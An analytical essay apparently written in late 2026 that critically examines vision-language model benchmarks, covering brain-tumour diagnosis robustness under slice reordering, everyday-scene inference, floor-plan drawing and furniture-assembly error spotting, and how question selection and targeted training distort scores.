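In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) gave four VLMs magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) brain scans of 90 patients, typically with about 20 flat images, called slices, each. Half had a glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, which spreads there from another part of the body. The models had to name the tumour type or answer that they were unsure. Laboratory tests on tissue from each tumour supplied the correct answers.

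The researchers then changed the order of the slices, which leaves the medical evidence the same. When they reversed the order, GPT-5.4 changed its answer about which side of the brain the tumour was on in 22.1% of cases with one type of scan and 28.4% with another. Most of these changes were swaps between left and right. The correct side stayed the same, because reversing the stack does not mirror the individual images.

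Some of this may be general inconsistency. Rewording the prompt while keeping the slices in their original order changed the stated side in 14.0% and 12.5% of cases. Khoramfar and colleagues set the models to minimise random sampling, but hosted models can still give different answers to identical requests, and the team did not report testing how often this happened.

Reversing the slices caused more left-right swaps than shuffling them at random (15.1% versus 9.3% on one type of scan and 20.5% versus 11.4% on the other). If disorder alone caused the swaps, shuffling should have produced more of them. The model may instead have treated the reversed stack as a head seen from the opposite end, where left and right change places. That would be a systematic error, and a developer could perhaps correct it by stating the viewing direction. With fewer than 90 patients in each comparison, the difference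 could also be due to chance.

Diagnoses changed too. In each cell below, the first figure is for contrast scans, taken after an injection that highlights active tumour tissue, and the second is for T2 scans, which are sensitive to water in the tissue.

| Contrast / T2 scans (%) | Correct diagnosis | Diagnosis changed, slices reversed | Diagnosis changed, tumour names swapped in prompt | Diagnosis given without tumour slices |
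|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 63 | 11 / 21 | 7 / 11 | 59 / 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72 / 52 | 6 / 14 | 6 / 11 | 27 / 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60 / 46 | 8 / 17 | 14 / 17 | 31 / 1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 64 / 48 | 24 / 49 | 59 / 68 | 76 / 28 |

Average accuracy hides much of this instability. Reversing the T2 slices changed GPT-5.4's diagnosis for 13 of 90 patients, ten from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. Its accuracy therefore rose from 52% to 60%, although its medical ability had not changed. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, changed its diagnosis for 44 patients. About 20 of these went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, so most of the instability cancelled out in the average.

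For the last column, the researchers removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The models then had little basis for choosing between the two tumour types, so the sensible answer was "unsure", but MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 76% of patients on contrast scans. The remaining images may have contained a few clues, because a large tumour can displace tissue in neighbouring slices.

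Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

### Missing knowledge or unstable answers

A model can give consistent diagnoses without being able to tell the two tumours apart. One that always answered "glioblastoma" would score 50% on these scans and never change its diagnosis. Another might recognise the signs of both tumours and score 70%, but change its diagnosis whenever the slices were reordered. More medical training could help the first model, while the second would need to become less sensitive to how the scans are presented.

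GPT-5.4's results on T2 scans suggest that it had both problems. It usually found the tumour. On average, the slices it listed as showing the tumour overlapped by 77% with the experts' list (slices in both lists divided by slices in either). But its diagnosis was right only 52% of the time. Simple statistical classifiers reached 78 to 79% on the same scans, so the images contain useful information about the type of tumour. The classifiers had considerable help from neuroradiologists' outlines of each tumour and from training on other patients in the same collection. Still, GPT-5.4 apparently could not interpret much of what it had found, and its diagnoses also changed with the order of the slices.

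Khoramfar and colleagues also report that altering the order changed diagnoses but barely changed the average overlap with the experts' slices. They take this as a sign that the models find the tumour and diagnose it through separate processes. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it compares an average with a count of individual changes. GPT-5.4's lists of slices could have changed for many patients without changing the average.

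As with the mazes, a more direct test would replace the image with text, here a specialist's description of the scan. Khoramfar and colleagues cite a 2025 study of chest-imaging quiz cases that separated image reading from reasoning for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both models reasoned well from text, and their main limitation was reading the images.

The same approach would work for other specialist images. In radar images, for example, calm water usually looks dark because it reflects the signal away from the sensor. If a model labels a lake as a shadow but answers correctly once given this fact, the error came from missing information. If the model has the fact and its answer still changes with the wording of the question, more facts about radar are unlikely to help.

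MedGemma was the least consistent of the four models, despite its medical training. Swapping the two names in the prompt changed most of its diagnoses. But it also differs from the others in size and design, so its medical training may not explain the inconsistency.

The scans came from ordinary care at several hospitals, but the task was much simpler than clinical use. Every patient had one of two types of tumour, with equal numbers of each. In a hospital, a patient might have an infection, a different tumour or nothing wrong, and the doctors would also know the patient's history. We therefore can't use the test to estimate how many patients a model would harm or help.

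Real use also brings changes that nobody thought to test. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, from the publication Understanding Robots, gives examples from industry. A walking robot made by Fauna Robotics coped with almost every floor until a rough, high-friction carpet tripped it up. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers did not, which greatly affected the robot's performance. Neither case is about VLMs, but a VLM could face a similar unforeseen problem if a hospital system exported slices in an unexpected order.

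### New questions about everyday scenes

In January 2026, the best model scored 49.7% on *BabyVision*, a set of basic visual tasks that young children find easy, compared with 94.1% for adults. Much stronger models have appeared since. BabyVision tests whether models can see what is in an image, whereas *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, published in October 2026, tests what they can infer from it, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stops running after a bus.

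The benchmark has 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about videos. Models answer in their own words. Claude Opus 5 checks each answer against a human-written reference and a list of facts, and the answer counts as correct only if it contains every required fact. Most models had three attempts at each question. Their score is the average over the attempts, whereas VIALS-AA gives credit only when all three are right.

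| Accuracy (%) | All | Time and causes | Physical and spatial | Social | Patterns and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 97.0 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.0 | 38.1 | 35.2 | 21.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no image or video | 6.6 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

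Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark's public leaderboard, has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it isn't clear whether Argon or Astra is better. The choice of judge made little difference. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash graded the same answers from five models, they ranked the models identically, and no model's score differed by more than 3.6 points between judges.

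The low score without images or videos is good evidence that models need them. The score may slightly understate what guessing can achieve, because the prompt for this test told the model not to guess. Without the image or video, GPT-6 Astra answered 67 questions correctly at least once, but only four on all three attempts. Many of the correct answers were to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat had passed in front of another boat or behind it.

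The question writers took their images and videos from Wikimedia Commons, Openverse and the Internet Archive, which are all public, so developers may have trained models on some of this material. Earlier training data is unlikely to include the questions, but it almost certainly includes street scenes and sports matches. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether models can answer new questions about familiar kinds of scene.

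The video scores also depend on how many frames of each video a model receives. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 33.8% with at most 10 frames and 51.7% with at most 500. Kimi K3 could take only 100 frames and GLM-5.3 Flash only 60, so the comparison between models is not quite fair on longer videos.

### Where seeing ends and reasoning begins

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by their main cause. It attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging the direction someone is facing, and 41% to inference about things the scene only implies, such as a person's intention. Another 5% were failures of reasoning, in which the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion.

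Claude Opus 5 assigned these labels from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without the image. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 40 tokens, roughly two sentences, which is often too little to show where the model went wrong. For example, when asked whether a diver could see a black fish, Astra answered that the fish was in front of the diver with a clear line of sight, but the diver was facing the other way. Astra might have misread which way the diver was facing (a perception failure), or read it correctly and worked out the line of sight wrongly (a reasoning failure).

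In another question, Astra had to judge whether two more books would fit on a shelf. It answered that there was too little space in front of the separator. According to the reference answer, the books would fit if someone pushed the others upright and to the left. Astra may have judged the visible gap correctly but not accounted for moving the books, yet a label based on its answer could easily attribute the error to its perception of size.

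The totals also depend on how the team defines the categories. The largest single cause of failure, at 21%, was missing the decisive cue, which the team counts as a failure of inference. If the cue was visible and the model overlooked it, we could just as well call this a failure of perception. Perception would then account for about 75% of the failures and inference for 20%.

Results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that the 5% figure is too low. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose by about 11 points from the lowest setting to the highest, which removed nearly a fifth of its failures. The gain was about 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The image was the same at every setting, so Astra's extra reasoning must have prevented many errors that would be labelled as having another cause. For instance, longer reasoning may help a model reconsider what an ambiguous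 shape is.

The benchmark's writers also designed it to need little formal reasoning. They left out calculation and specialist knowledge, so models had few opportunities to fail at either. The low share of reasoning failures is therefore very weak evidence of how well these models would handle a long geometry problem.

Letting models look again gives better evidence than the labels. The team ran four models on 388 of the questions in harnesses with tools for cropping, enlarging and sampling more frames. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra from 54.4% to 59.3%. Across the four models, cases where a model missed the decisive cue fell from 154 to 110, but cases where it mistook an overlap in the picture for alignment in the scene fell only from 102 to 101.

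Enlarging an image does not help a model judge depth, and measuring a flat picture more precisely can make the model more confident in a wrong answer. In one example, the question was where a lightbulb would land if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered that the bulb hung behind a man and would land behind him. With tools, it measured the bulb's position in the picture, drew a vertical line down from it and concluded that the bulb would hit the man's head. It noted that the bulb might be further back, but dismissed the possibility.

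The two Claude models also used 12 to 14 times as many tokens with tools, so some of their improvement may come from longer reasoning and not from a closer look. This matters less for the two OpenAI models, which used at most about twice as many tokens and improved by only 5 to 8 points.

### What the human scores mean

Twenty people answered the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, and the reported counts imply one human answer per question. They scored 93.1% on the 522 questions, with a standard error of about 1 point, so chance cannot explain their lead of nearly 40 points over the best model. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* does not say whether the twenty had also written or reviewed any of the questions, which would have given them an advantage.

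The way the questions were chosen raises the human score. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review left 522. Reviewers dropped any question they could not agree on. If people would give the reference answer 95% of the time on one question and 70% on another, the first has an 86% chance of passing three independent reviewers and the second 34%. With equal numbers of both kinds, this filter would raise human accuracy from 82.5% to about 88%.

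Dropping ambiguous questions is still sensible, because a model should not lose marks for a reasonable answer that the writer didn't think of, but it may raise the models' scores. The reviewers also removed questions whose answers became obvious in an enlarged image, and models might have done well on those. So neither the 93.1% nor the 53.6% estimates accuracy on the questions people ordinarily ask about photographs.

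Some reference answers are disputable. One question asks what caused a pile of debris, and the reference answer is that nobody can tell from the image. According to another reference answer, a woman looking down is paying less attention to a meeting than a man looking at the camera. The benchmark's makers acknowledge that scores on questions about people's thoughts and feelings measure agreement with the annotators, who may not represent everyone.

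On other tasks, human performance is a much lower standard. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its interior. People and Gemini 4 Carbon both score 0.586, on a scale where 0 is a random plan and 1 is a perfect one.

Half of the score depends on whether the plan connects the right rooms:

connection score = correct connections ÷ all connections in either the drawn or the true plan

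If an apartment has five connections and a model draws four of them plus one that doesn't exist, it scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, for connections. The rest of the score covers the number of rooms and doors, how many doors each room has, and similar features. A mirror image of the correct plan gets full marks, so a model can succeed without distinguishing left from right.

Gemini 4 Carbon drew all 50 apartments, but people drew only 12 of them. If the 12 were unusually easy or hard, the two scores are not comparable. Even if they were typical, the human average is imprecise. If scores varied between apartments with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for 12 apartments would be about 0.06, which is larger than the gap between the human score and that of the next-best model, Gemini 4 Argon (0.544).

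The models also kept a notepad from one apartment to the next, and the best ones used it to record how apartments are typically laid out. That is a legitimate way to learn, but a plan based on a typical layout could beat a random one with little help from the photographs.

### Three pieces of furniture

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could spot mistakes in partly assembled IKEA furniture. Its staff built three products, sometimes making deliberate mistakes, and took 60 photographs during assembly. As Tom's Guide reports, a model receives a photograph, the assembly manual, a tool for enlarging the image and a way to run Python code. It has to determine whether there is a mistake and, if so, which step went wrong and how.

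| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best model in September 2026 | 80 |

Even with 60 photographs, a rise from 28% to 80% is far too large to be chance. If the photographs were independent, Astra's score would have a 95% confidence interval of about 68 to 88%. But according to Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA*, Epoch sometimes continued building after a mistake, so several photographs may show the same mistake. All 60 also come from three products, so the uncertainty about other furniture is considerably larger. Epoch warns that it is hard to tell how far the results apply to other physical tasks.

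A photograph's difficulty depended on how subtle the mistake was, the camera angle and how far assembly had continued after the mistake. IKEA's own complexity rating had no clear connection with difficulty, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *让 AI 学会“挑刺*. A new product that is easy to assemble could therefore still be hard for a model to check.

Models also made different kinds of errors. Gemini and Qwen models almost always reported a fault, even when there was none, while older OpenAI and Anthropic models often missed real faults. Part of a model's improvement could therefore come from a better threshold for reporting faults, without any change in how well it perceives the parts. Distinguishing the two would require separate scores for correct and faulty assemblies.

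Checking someone else's work is also easier than doing it. As Xataka points out, recognising that a panel is on backwards does not show that a model could plan the assembly, let alone handle the parts.

### Why hard questions make models look weak

Benchmark makers often want questions that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes cannot measure progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often calibrated to show progress over earlier AI rather than to compare AI with people. If makers keep the questions that a particular model failed, that model will look weaker than it is, and later models will seem to have improved more than they have.

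Suppose the makers start with 1,000 questions, 600 fairly easy and 400 hard. They run an old model once and keep only the questions it gets wrong. On average, this leaves 30 easy questions and 200 hard ones, or 230 in total.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer, easy questions | 95% | 98% |
| Chance of a correct answer, hard questions | 50% | 60% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | 77% | 83% |
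| First attempt on the 230 selected questions | 0% | 65% |
| Second attempt on the 230 selected questions | 56% | 65% |

The new model is 6 points better on the full set but appears 65 points better on the selected one. Most of that gap comes from bad luck in the old model's first attempt, and running the old model again reduces it to 9 points. The gap is still larger than 6 points because the selected set has a higher share of hard questions. Taori and colleagues found a similar effect with ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose steeply for models better than the one used to select the photographs.

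*Humanity's Sixth Sense* does not describe filtering out questions that models could answer, so it may be free of this distortion. But its focus on inference makes it harder than an ordinary set of questions about photographs.

The choice of tasks can also decide which model comes first. On RoboDojo, a simulated robotics benchmark with 42 tasks, GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score, ahead of specialised robot models. It led because it did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, though it struggled with those that need precise movement. Understanding Robots argues that another model might have come first if the benchmark had included even a couple more of the tasks Astra was weak at.

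### General progress or training for the test

When scores on a benchmark rise fast, models may have become better in general, developers may have trained them for that kind of question, or both. Hong and colleagues compare training for a benchmark to preparing a student for a school exam.

Seventeen models have scores on both *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and *Blueprint-Bench 2* (counting Gemini 4 Argon's later result), and the rank correlation between the two sets is 0.88. The tasks are quite different, so separate training for each test is unlikely to explain such close agreement. However, newer and larger models tend to do better at most things, which would produce the same pattern even if the tests had no special visual skill in common. Developers might also have trained models on a wide range of spatial tasks that helped with both tests.

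Some models improved on only one of the two tests. GPT-6 Luna, for example, scored 0.312 on floor plans, well above the 0.226 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which tests how well models interpret everyday scenes, it scored 21.0%, no better than its predecessor's 21.6%.

Floor plans in *Blueprint-Bench 2* also have to follow strict formatting rules. Five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, scored no better than a random plan, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.336. Gemini 3.5 Flash could have scored higher partly because it followed the rules more reliably. But formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Andon Labs notes that all the models got the number of rooms about 90% right and that the weaker ones mostly failed to work out which rooms connect.

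Dates help rule out some kinds of targeted training. Andon Labs released *Blueprint-Bench 2* in May 2026, when the best score was 0.362, so developers had time to prepare later models for it. Epoch published its furniture results in September 2026. If it had kept the photographs private until then, no developer could have trained on them, though some could have trained on other manuals and assembly photographs. The questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* are now public, so future gains on it will be harder to interpret than the first scores. Scale Labs says it only adds a model to its leaderboards the first time the model's developer encounters the questions, but it cannot easily check what was in the model's training data.

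Visual skill also seems to develop partly independently of overall ability. IT之家 reports that Kimi K3, the best Chinese open-weight model on the furniture test, was about seven months behind the leading models on that test but only about 4.4 months behind in overall ability. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model close to the best on text will also be close on images.

The most useful check would be to test the same skill on new material. Epoch could photograph three more products, with different parts and mistakes, and run Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra on them. If most of the 52-point gap remained, Astra's improvement would extend to other furniture. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a less similar test, with multiple-choice questions about furniture-assembly videos, such as which connection was made first. A model that had only learned to compare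 photographs with manuals would have less of an advantage there.
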